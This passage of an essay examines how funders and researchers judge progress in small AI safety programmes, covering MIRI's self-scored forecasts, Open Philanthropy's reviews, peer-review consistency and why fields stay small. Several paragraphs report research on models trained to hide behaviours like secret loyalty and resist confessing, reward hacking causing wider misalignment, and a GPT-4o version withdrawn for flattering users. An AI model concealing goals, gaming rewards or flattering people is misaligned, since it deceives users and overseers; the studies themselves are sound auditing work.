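Marks agreed that bad measures are worse than none, but thought Ngo had given no reason to think this one was bad. Researchers can demonstrate an insight by solving a problem that nobody else can solve, as atomic physicists did in 1945 by producing a far bigger explosion than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Marks thought Ngo's argument actually counted against setting any concrete problem in advance, with or without a number.

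Two other commenters had narrower doubts. Fabien Roger expected most tools to work either almost always or almost never on a given test model, which would make building good test models more important than small rises in the score. Ryan Greenblatt worried mainly that the test models would be too unlike the dangerous ones. Simply provoking current models into misbehaving works well because they are bad at hiding information, but Greenblatt didn't expect this to work on the systems that matter most.

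Six months later, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provided much of what Marks had asked for. The researchers trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, in which a second AI model writes varied openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0 percent. A method that adjusts the model's internal workings to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3 percent. Some tools produced good clues when tested alone but didn't help the agent, which the researchers might not have discovered without a common score.

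The results also support Greenblatt's worry. The best tool succeeded up to 86.6 percent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but its advantage mostly disappeared on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these a dangerous model would resemble.

A rising score is likely if auditors are getting better at catching dangerous models, but it is also fairly likely if they are only getting better at catching test models. The ratio of the first likelihood to the second is therefore probably only slightly above 1. Marks suggested raising it by including problems that nobody planted. For example, an auditor could examine the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users, without being told what was wrong with it.

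Ngo's objection applies more strongly to research that still needs new concepts, such as MIRI's, than to auditing, where success at finding a planted behaviour is at least well defined. But whether a young field is healthy or every bet in it is failing, a funder would be unsure which bets are succeeding. A funder who accepts Ngo's view can still spread money over several bets and ask each group what it expects to understand in two years that it doesn't now.

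## Who can judge progress when few people understand the work?

In a very small field, the people who best understand a programme's research are often the ones doing it. MIRI is a useful test case for how well such researchers can judge their own progress, because it scored itself for several years and a sceptical funder reviewed some of the same work.

### MIRI's scores for itself

MIRI forecast how much progress it would make in each research area and later scored the results. Its scale, set out in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), runs from 1 ("limited" progress) through 3 ("modest") to 5 ("sizable"). The score depends on the most important results in an area, so one large result counts for more than many small ones. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's theoretical work, forecast and scored 2018:

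| Area | Subject | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How a system should reason about the effects of its choices | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | How a system can model a world that is bigger than itself and contains it | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | How to build a capable system that people can trust with a task | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | How to stop parts of a system working against each other | 2 | 2 |
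| Other | | 2 | 2 |

MIRI's forecasts add up to 12 and the scores to 8, a shortfall of 4 points, or 0.8 per area. The percentage shortfall doesn't measure how much less progress there was than MIRI expected, because it depends on where the scale starts. It is 33 percent on this scale, which starts at 1, but the same results on a scale from 0 to 4 would give totals of 7 and 3, a shortfall of 57 percent.

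MIRI divided its research differently in earlier years, but still into five areas, so the totals are roughly comparable. The last column adds up how far each forecast was from its score, in either direction.

| Year | Total forecast | Total score | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 2016 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| 2017 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 2018 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

Over the four years, the forecasts and the scores both add up to 48, so MIRI wasn't too optimistic overall. It was much worse at predicting where progress would happen. For 2016 and 2017, its forecasts were off by 10 points in total, while repeating each area's score from the year before would have given an error of 7.

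Six of those 10 points came from "Vingean reflection", the study of how an AI system could trust its own reasoning or a more intelligent successor. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), the group had seen no major advance there since 2012 and had planned to give it less attention. Then Garrabrant and colleagues developed *logical induction*, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. It unexpectedly solved several of the old problems. A group that discovered nothing surprising would probably have made better forecasts, so accurate forecasts aren't a sign of good research.

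### Problems with the scores

Garrabrant was judging his own forecasts and, in part, his own research. He doesn't seem to have been lenient. A probability result that MIRI wrote up in 2018 would have raised the score for embedded world-models from 1 to 2, but he counted it towards 2017 because MIRI had produced it that year. Still, nobody outside MIRI could check what "modest" progress meant.

The early forecasts also reached the public late. MIRI published its expectations for 2015 together with the results, in *2015 in review* (2016). Nate Soares, then its executive director, made the forecasts for 2016 early that year, but MIRI (2016) did not publish them until August. He forecast "sizable" progress on logical uncertainty, and in the same post MIRI said it would soon announce a "sizable" result on it. Readers had to trust that the forecast came before the result. Soares promised that from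 2017 he would publish his forecasts early in the year.

Changing the categories hid some forecasting errors. In 2016, MIRI had forecast scores of 1 for Vingean reflection and 3 for each of two other areas, but the actual scores were 4, 1 and 2. When it later merged most of the work in these areas into "robust delegation", the three bad forecasts became a single forecast of 3 with a score of 4. MIRI itself warned readers about this. Merging areas also tends to raise scores, because one good result is enough to give the whole area a high score.

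MIRI also made at least one clerical mistake. In its review of 2017, MIRI (2018) listed its 2016 forecast for embedded world-models as 3, but two of its other posts list it as 5. An outsider keeping the record might have noticed the discrepancy.

The biggest problem was that the scores left out research that MIRI didn't expect to publish soon. In 2018 MIRI withheld more research than Garrabrant had expected when he made his forecasts, so part of the 4-point shortfall may be successful work that stayed private. MIRI told readers not to use the scores as a proxy for its overall progress. It described progress on its new, mostly private research only in words, as "steady and significant", though slower than it would have liked. It made no forecasts for 2019 because it couldn't predict what it would publish.

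### Why MIRI kept its research private

In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private by default. It feared that a good theory of how to align AI systems might also help people build more powerful ones.

MIRI explained the risk of publishing with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors in a calculation but doesn't make the calculation faster, so it would be safe to publish something similar. But probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which example its own results would resemble. Its researchers also reported that they thought more freely in closed retreats, where they didn't have to ask whether an idea was dangerous while they were still developing it.

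The group expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. Outsiders would give it less feedback, new researchers would be harder to recruit and assess, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. Secrecy may still have been worthwhile if the danger was real. But to a donor, a secret programme that is succeeding looks much the same as one that is failing.

In mid-2015, MIRI was looking for ways to get public feedback from independent researchers, and a year later it still listed this as an unfinished goal. The most thorough outside review came from a possible donor.

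### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, was considering a large grant to MIRI and found its work especially difficult to evaluate. It therefore set up an unusually thorough review:

- MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, which would show what further hires might contribute.
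- Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, shared the first four papers, with two advisers on each.
- Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers.
- Daniel Dewey, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and how it related to AI risk.
- The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

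They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its main agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research the funder might support. They were less sure of the second conclusion, and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable.

Most of MIRI's work struck reviewers as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. That comparison may be a little unfair, because a student usually works on problems that somebody else has already stated clearly, while much of MIRI's work was to state the problems.

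The advisers agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning (the use of large neural networks) within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems use deep learning, so their doubts look reasonable.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have met much of MIRI's funding need. It thought a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it gave something partly because it wasn't confident in its own verdict. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI credit for describing the problem of aligning AI with human values when few others were paying attention, and for the time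 its staff had spent on the review.

Outsiders could at least check the mathematics. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) published many of the reviews, and Soares answered them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). One reviewer found several gaps in the proofs of a paper on learning from delayed feedback. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. The same reviewer asked why the paper hadn't used a simpler standard method, and Soares replied that the paper contained an example built to show that this method fails. The reviewer therefore caught a real weakness but may have missed part of the argument.

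### A bad review that MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict them. Soares gave these chances for the opinions of outside reviewers, and said he hadn't thought about the numbers very hard:

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressive |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Unimpressive |
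| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |

Soares's estimates of the chance that reviewers would like each paper add up to 0.63, so he expected them to like about one at most. They clearly liked one, but he had given that paper only a 10 percent chance.

MIRI also predicted that, without time for much longer discussions, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the techniques people eventually use to make AI safe will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for five years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that". Reviewers do react this way to good ideas, but also to ideas that really are obvious.

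If MIRI was right about reviewers, their bad opinion was weak evidence. Suppose a funder starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that MIRI has made substantial progress. The funder believes that reviewers would be unimpressed 80 percent of the time if it had, and 95 percent of the time if it hadn't. After a bad review, the chance of substantial progress falls only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 46 percent

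A second funder thinks reviewers would be unimpressed by real progress only 30 percent of the time. For this funder, the same review lowers the chance to 24 percent.

MIRI's prediction mostly came true, but that doesn't show which funder is right. A group that had made little progress, and suspected as much, would have made the same prediction. The first funder should also be much more impressed by a good review, which would raise the chance of substantial progress from 50 to 80 percent.

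Soares made another prediction that was riskier for MIRI. He said he would be "very surprised" if one of Open Philanthropy's advisers understood precisely why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood the *Inductive Coherence* paper, and still thought that the result had no bearing on the question. This would have been a good test, because MIRI couldn't have dismissed an adviser as confused if they understood its reasons and rejected them. But even after Dewey's 100 hours, Open Philanthropy was "not confident" that it fully understood MIRI's research, so the test was inconclusive.

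Few AI developers would spend 100 hours on a theory before deciding whether to use it. Even if MIRI's reasons were good, it needed a shorter explanation to persuade other people to use its ideas.

### What changed the funder's mind

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the earlier amount and about half of MIRI's budget.

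The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and the funder had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Most of the funder's advisers remained sceptical, but the funder was now more confident that the research had at least "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

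Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI a larger grant because it had made several more grants in AI safety and therefore worried less that a large one to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. That reason was unrelated to the quality of the research, so the size of the increase overstates how much Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research had improved.

Logical induction was one of the five results in the 2016 review, but no outside reviewer saw it. MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation. MIRI might have received a larger grant in 2016 if the result had not been confidential.

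In its response to the first review, MIRI (2016) said that two of the papers reviewers disliked had led directly to logical induction. One gave a method for respecting logical relations between mathematical claims, and the other gave a method for learning from patterns in them. Soares agreed that neither paper was very compelling by itself. But MIRI found it interesting that the simplest versions of the two methods didn't work together, and the attempt to combine them produced the better theory. Reviewers who judge papers one at a time can easily miss this sort of progress, so a funder should let a programme submit a series of related results and explain how they connect.

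One reviewer's enthusiasm is limited evidence that work is valuable. If each reviewer has a 5 percent chance of being enthusiastic about work of little value, a funder that asks ten independent reviewers has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one who is (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Funders should therefore publish how many reviewers they asked, along with the most favourable opinion.

### How often do ordinary reviewers agree?

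Reviewers also disagree in large fields with plenty of experts. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested this in 2014. The programme chairs randomly divided the reviewers into two committees and had both independently judge 170 of the 1,678 submissions. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee would have taken it.

NeurIPS ran another experiment in 2021. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23.0 percent of the papers. That sounds fairly low, but each committee rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. The acceptance rate was 22.7 percent, and two committees that picked papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on

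2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1 percent

of them. The real committees therefore disagreed about 35 percent less often than random ones.

Disagreement affected a larger share of the accepted papers. Each committee accepted about 22.7 percent of all the papers. If both accepted papers at the same rate, the papers that each accepted and the other rejected made up about 11.5 percent of the total, so about half of the papers one committee accepted would have failed with the other. Some of the disagreements were over papers that a committee had marked as borderline, and when the researchers ignored these, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0 to 16.0 percent. But one committee also rejected 13 papers that the other wanted to honour as "spotlights".

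A funder can reduce this kind of inconsistency by asking more people. If each reviewer has a 65 percent chance of being right about whether a paper is good, the majority of three reviewers will be right 72 percent of the time, and the majority of nine 83 percent.

However, this works only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all nine misunderstand why a problem matters, they will agree and still be wrong. MIRI complained about a shared mistake of this kind, and the NeurIPS experiments can't show how common such mistakes are, because both committees came from the same community. A funder should consult more reviewers if the first ones disagree, and find someone from a different background if they all agree but share the same one.

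### CLR's turn to work that outsiders can judge

CLR relied mainly on its own staff to judge its research. For its review of 2021, senior staff listed the group's outputs and answered guiding questions, such as whether CLR was becoming a group that could have an outsized influence on research relevant to s-risks. They concluded that it was better placed than a year earlier on every dimension of that question. They also admitted some failures. For example, work on risks from malevolent people had progressed more slowly than planned because a key researcher had been ill.

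CLR collected systematic feedback on its events. Summer fellows who answered its survey gave an average of 9.9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend the fellowship to a friend with a similar background. CLR had no comparable feedback on its research, and no systematic evaluation by outsiders. It had planned to fix this in 2021 but lacked the staff time. It also thought its unusual priorities would make suitable evaluation difficult.

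Secrecy made progress harder to judge, although CLR's reason for it was different from MIRI's. CLR thought that drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful, so it left much of its research unpublished. It acknowledged that this made it difficult to give the public an informative account of its progress.

For 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk planned a research agenda that outsiders could easily understand, made up of experiments on language models. The group considered three subjects: the personas that models develop, how models behave in long interactions with each other, and how AI could help with strategy research. It aimed to become known as a leader in one such area by the end of the year.

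The Center on Long-Term Risk chose personas, and the results were encouraging. It took part in the original research on emergent misalignment and contributed to a paper showing that the same problem can arise when a model learns from examples of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). It also led work on "inoculation prompting", in which developers ask for a bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. Concurrent and follow-up work at Anthropic found the technique effective against reward hacking and the wider misalignment it can cause.

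This was much better evidence than the guiding questions had produced, because researchers outside CLR had tested the idea themselves. But they tested whether the technique works, not whether malicious personas are an important cause of s-risks. Much of CLR's strategic research was still private, so outsiders could check its experiments more easily than its reasons for choosing them.

Other parts of the plan went less well. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had hoped to hire three researchers but reported hiring one. Its executive director stepped down in January and its research director left in August. CLR had set a date for becoming a leader in its chosen area, but its review of the year didn't say whether it had succeeded. Its *Transparency* page, updated in October 2026, lists activities and budgets for each year but no outside evaluations of the research.

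### Better ways to review small programmes

A programme that forecasts its own progress should let somebody else score that progress. The scorer would need an example of each score, and MIRI's record could supply some, such as logical induction for a 5. The scorer should also compare the forecasts with those of a simple rule, such as predicting that last year's scores will repeat. Private research could be scored this way too if researchers showed their forecasts and results to a trusted outsider, who published only the scores. This might have allowed MIRI to continue its forecasts in 2019.

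A funder could pair expert reviewers who share the programme's premises with reviewers who don't. The first group can judge whether the programme is making progress on its own agenda, and the second can judge whether the agenda is worth pursuing. Open Philanthropy partly separated these judgements by asking different questions. It asked outside reviewers about matters such as the novelty and difficulty of the results. It asked its advisers how much progress the results represented on MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda, and how much such results would help with AI risk. Soares gave *Inductive Coherence* a 45 percent chance of a "good" from an adviser on progress but only 20 percent on AI risk, a difference that a single overall mark would have hidden.

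Sympathetic reviewers may also be friends or former colleagues. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy left out some older papers partly to avoid a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy thought his relative optimism might come from a deeper understanding of the problem, but sympathy could also explain it. To deal with this, a funder could ask each sceptical reviewer to explain the programme's reasoning until its researchers agree that the explanation is correct, and only then to give a verdict. The researchers couldn't easily dismiss a bad verdict as a misunderstanding, and if they never accepted anyone's explanation, the funder would learn something from that too.

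Confidential review would suit both MIRI's secrecy and CLR's. A few outsiders would read the private work, agree not to reveal it and publish a short verdict. The reviewers should choose some of the documents at random, since a programme that picks its own will pick the best. The main weakness is that the public has to trust the reviewers without seeing the evidence. Donors who read about MIRI's 2017 grant were in a similar position, since Open Philanthropy gave the enthusiastic reviewer's credentials but not their name or detailed arguments. Publishing the reviewers' names and any links they have to the programme would help.

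These reviews take time, but they can be cheap compared with the grants. If an expert charged $200 an hour, 100 hours of work would cost $20,000, or 4 percent of MIRI's $500,000 grant. It would make no sense to spend that much reviewing a $20,000 grant, so several small donors might share one review.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a more general set of eight principles, including independent verification, with a scoring guide that funders, laboratories and publishers could use. A four-level "disclosure ladder" is meant to reconcile openness with keeping dangerous or commercially sensitive information private, and a separate procedure deals with disputes about dangerous information.

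Navaie checked ten alignment papers in a pilot study. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks properly, but none cited an outside test of its main claim, whether a replication, an audit or an attempt to make the system fail. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a test could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie also scored all ten papers alone, a weakness the pilot shares with MIRI's self-assessment. A larger study is under way, with at least 30 papers and a second scorer from outside.

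The pilot may also underestimate how much checking takes place, because a new paper can't cite a replication that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic's follow-up work on inoculation prompting, for example, came too late for the original paper to cite. A fairer test would look for replications a year or two after publication.

In a separate test on eight papers, scores under the new rules had an agreement of 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. So people can probably apply the rules consistently, but nobody has yet shown that research with higher scores is more reliable. The rules are also designed for claims about safety, while a paper like *Inductive Coherence* mostly contains proofs. For such papers, a funder could ask one outsider to check the proofs and another to explain, without the authors' help, what the result is for.

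## Why do some research communities stay small?

A research community may stay small because its central claims are weak and outsiders are right to stay away. This is the simplest explanation, and the community's members have an obvious motive to prefer another.

A research community's small size is poor evidence that its ideas are wrong, because most outsiders never examine them. The reactions of qualified people who did examine them are more useful. Suppose that 30 economists each spend a month on the theory of bargaining between AI systems. If 25 of them drop it and most give the same objection, the theory probably has a problem. If no outside economist has ever spent a month on it, the lack of economists in the field is very weak evidence against the theory. People who lose interest tend to leave without explaining why, but a programme could ask them. MIRI's critics did explain their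 objections. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical after studying MIRI's research, and their scepticism is stronger evidence against it than the small number of researchers involved.

AI safety as a whole has grown. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, including about 600 in technical research. But some kinds of theoretical work still have only a few dozen researchers, and a community that size can fail to grow for several reasons, even if its claims are good.

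### Too few supervisors

Newcomers to a difficult subject usually need close supervision, and few people may be able to give it. In an invented example, a community has 40 researchers, 10 of whom can supervise. Each supervisor brings in one newcomer every two years, so the community gains five people a year. If 12 percent of its members leave each year, it loses 4.8. The general formula is

growth per year = s × b − d

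where s is the share of members who can supervise, b is the number of newcomers each supervisor brings in per year, and d is the share of members who leave. In the example, growth is 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.005, or half a percent a year.

The number of applicants doesn't appear in the formula. With 50 applicants a year the community accepts one in ten, and with 5,000 it accepts one in a thousand, but it grows equally slowly in both cases. Other changes make much more difference:

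| Change | Join per year | Leave per year | Growth | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4.8 | 0.5% | 139 |
| 14 of the 40 can supervise | 7 | 4.8 | 5.5% | 13 |
| Half as many people leave | 5 | 2.4 | 6.5% | 11 |
| Each supervisor brings in one newcomer every year | 10 | 4.8 | 13% | 6 |

The last column assumes that the share of supervisors stays constant as the community grows, which may be optimistic because newcomers take years to become supervisors. The community would also start to shrink if one supervisor took a job at an AI company and nobody replaced them, because only 4.5 people would then join each year, fewer than leave.

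Real organisations describe a similar shortage. In late 2025 MATS, a programme that pairs early-career AI safety researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many organisations had money to hire but lacked senior people who could supervise, so they chose recruits who needed little supervision. This left promising juniors without a place to train. A few larger organisations could have supervised more people but had capped their own staff numbers. MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews, and as a training programme it has some interest in the conclusion.

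AI tools may not do much to ease the shortage of supervisors. The interviewees reported that experienced engineers get more out of AI than juniors, who often accept badly designed code. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. If juniors lose the tasks they learn from, the shortage could get worse.

### The gap between applicants and researchers

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that applications to become a MATS fellow were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, while "deployed research talent" was growing by a factor of only 1.25. If both rates lasted for three years, applications would rise almost sixfold, while the number of working researchers would only roughly double.

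Kidd doesn't say whether the second figure covers former MATS fellows or the whole field. The estimated number of technical AI safety researchers grew at a similar rate, about 26 percent a year, from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025.

Kidd's figures also show that applications to be a mentor were growing even faster, by a factor of 2.2 a year, which fits the supervision explanation less well. Many of these applicants may lack experience, but if they don't, something else must be holding the field back. Kidd thinks it is a lack of training programmes and of people who start organisations, which leaves fellows with too few jobs after their training. Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest as a founder.

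Applications are an uncertain measure of how many suitable people want to join. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose roughly 20-fold in three years, which would be growth of about 2.7 times a year rather than 1.8. Public interest in AI also grew quickly over this period, and some of the new applicants may know little about the subject. A better measure would be the number of applicants MATS would accept if it had unlimited places.

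### Careers and money

Joining a small field can be a bad career move. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered AI alignment "very fringe". A doctoral student who chose it risked looking odd to future employers. Independent research on a grant is also risky, because someone who finds nothing in two years has little to show the next employer, whereas even a mediocre doctoral student leaves with a degree.

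Low pay also makes it hard for a small academic field to recruit. An average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary for technical staff at OpenAI, which competes for the same people. These obstacles have shrunk for AI safety in general, which one Harvard researcher called a "super, super hot topic" among students. They are probably still larger for theoretical work that has no clear use in current AI systems.

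Money for AI safety also comes from few sources. Transformer reports that since January 2024, Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder. Government research agencies in the United States have shown little interest in alignment research, and a small circle of donors with similar views pays for much of the field's training.

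Having several independent funders matters most for unusual ideas. Suppose a sound but unusual proposal has a 20 percent chance of appealing to any given funder. If five funders decide independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). If all five ask the same two advisers, the chance is closer to 20 percent.

Concentrated funding can also make a subfield grow quickly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour) "misguided". He attributed the surge to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Whether or not he is right about interpretability, a subject those grantmakers disliked would probably have stayed small even if it were good.

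### Unfamiliar premises

Some research looks worthwhile only to people who accept several unusual premises. Research on bargaining between AI systems matters most if powerful systems will act for different owners, if they will be able to make credible threats, if companies won't solve the problem by default, and if a theory written now will apply to those systems. Assuming the premises are independent, an insider who gives each one a 90 percent chance will put the chance that all four are true at about 66 percent, while an outsider who gives each one a 50 percent chance will put it at about 6 percent. Moderate differences on each premise therefore produce a large difference in how promising the field looks.

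The way a community presents its premises can make this worse. On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, some people have confidently claimed that AI systems might decide what to do based on what other, imagined AI systems would do. Krueger wrote on the forum that such claims lead some established academics to conclude that its members are overconfident and know very little. A theory with a strange premise can still be correct, however. To find out which premises are the obstacle, a programme could ask outsiders how likely they think each one is. It could then look for results that don't depend on the premise they find least likely.

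### Insularity

Shared premises also draw people together, sometimes so closely that they stop talking to anyone else. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community sustains itself by looking at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. Their opening example is a student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, chooses a career because of the discussions there, and later reads research on the same forums while working at an AI company. Navaie notes that the ethnography found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation and that its members risked all thinking alike.

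But Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that was gaining influence, with members throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so insularity doesn't always keep a community small. It may mostly affect who joins, and the community may then grow until it runs short of people who resemble its members. Research on s-risks would reach that limit much sooner than AI safety in general.

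Transformer reports that Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, found it much easier to take on someone familiar than to vet a stranger from the internet. In its interviews, MATS found the same preference across the field, with direct experience of working with someone counting for more than credentials or publications. This is sensible for an organisation that a bad hire would seriously harm, but it shuts out good people who have never met anyone in the field.

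Insular researchers can also waste effort. Language-processing researchers complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability ignored the main academic venues and "rediscovered" existing methods. Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write papers for them, or were too busy.

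Readers of the article made several objections, which Transformer published beneath it:

- The criticism was a few years out of date. Training organisations now recruit well beyond the original community, for example through advertisements on LinkedIn.
- Most MATS participants publish at a main academic conference.
- The UK's AI Security Institute had made a big push to involve academics, and had £15 million for grants but could fund only half of the projects it wanted to.
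- Academia is insular too, and might well do worse in a fair comparison.
- Close-knit groups work faster, and outside committees would slow them down without improving the research.

The first three points seem fair as a description of AI safety as a whole, but they apply less to small theoretical groups, whose work may not suit a machine learning conference. The argument about speed is also weaker for research that may take decades, because three months of outside review would delay it very little.

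### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology both grew very slowly for decades, and both went further than ignoring neighbouring fields. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at low temperatures after they die, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and half a century later companies had preserved only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build tiny machines, called assemblers, that would make almost anything by placing atoms precisely. Eric Drexler founded the field, and small numbers of people have promoted it since the mid-1980s.

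Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for Open Philanthropy, found that cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had similar histories. Early advocates of both wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and they attracted a lot of media attention. This irritated cryobiologists and chemists, who saw ideas with little scientific support getting more attention than their own research. Some wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in large sums of money. The advocates were also dismissive of these scientists, although both fields needed to recruit from them.

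The established scientists then kept the newcomers out. According to a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed their society's rules to block cryonicists from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. In nanotechnology, the US government's national initiative largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

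Muehlhauser was very uncertain that any of this slowed the two fields down. Their slow growth might be due entirely to doubts about whether anyone can revive a frozen person or build an assembler. Advocates may also have turned to the public because scientists had already rejected them. A better test would compare these cases with fields that sought publicity early and grew anyway.

The rest of nanotechnology attracted many researchers. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, counted 333,990 authors in the field between 1990 and 2010. Scientists were evidently willing to work on very small structures, so their objection was to Drexler's version in particular. That fits the explanation that its central claims were weak, but also the possibility of a personal quarrel.

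A young field can still learn from these cases to be polite to neighbouring scientists, which takes little effort and may help. Waiting for technical results before seeking publicity is harder to recommend as general advice, because a group like MIRI, which thinks a catastrophe may come soon, could lose its only chance to warn people.

### Drift to easier problems

A field can grow quickly while the number of people working on its original problem hardly changes. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth says he thinks most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of those that might decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

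Wentworth attributes the small size of some research communities partly to selection. In one example, Alice spends a few months studying how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on making AI systems debate each other, gets modest results, and stays.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. In each grant period, 10 percent of people on the hard problem and 60 percent of those on the easy one get results. Funders have no preference between the problems and renew only the grants of people who got results. On average, 5 people remain on the hard problem and 30 on the easy one after one period, and 0.5 and 18 after two. The share of people working on the hard problem has then fallen from half to under 3 percent.

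Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Researchers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, turn almost by reflex to something easier, and then find reasons why the easier work is useful. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with about the technical ability of a physics PhD and letting them form a mostly separate community. That might keep them from switching to easier work, but it would also make them more insular.

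Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* assumes that most researchers choose problems because they are easy, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. One critical reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth objects to is a sensible choice of tractable problems, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. Another found the account of how researchers avoid hard problems insightful, but thought that researchers with good judgement can do great work by following their curiosity.

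The easy problems might be the right ones to work on even if Wentworth's selection argument is correct. To check whether they are, funders could ask researchers which hard problem their work is a step towards, and what they would try next on that problem if the easier project succeeded. Funders could also renew some grants for people who failed but can explain exactly why.

#### How many people work on the hard problem?

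In June 2026, the forum post *PSA* claimed that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Its two authors listed the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. They later called their title "unnecessarily provocative" and said they had no firm view on which work should count. They also took no position on whether the small number was bad, and neither worked on alignment.

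A reply to *PSA* estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting those who study how to supervise AI systems and how training in one situation affects behaviour in another. It argued that developers may be able to align slightly superhuman systems with improved versions of current methods, then use those systems to help align the next ones. The reply also agreed that many people underrate methods meant to work however capable an AI system is.

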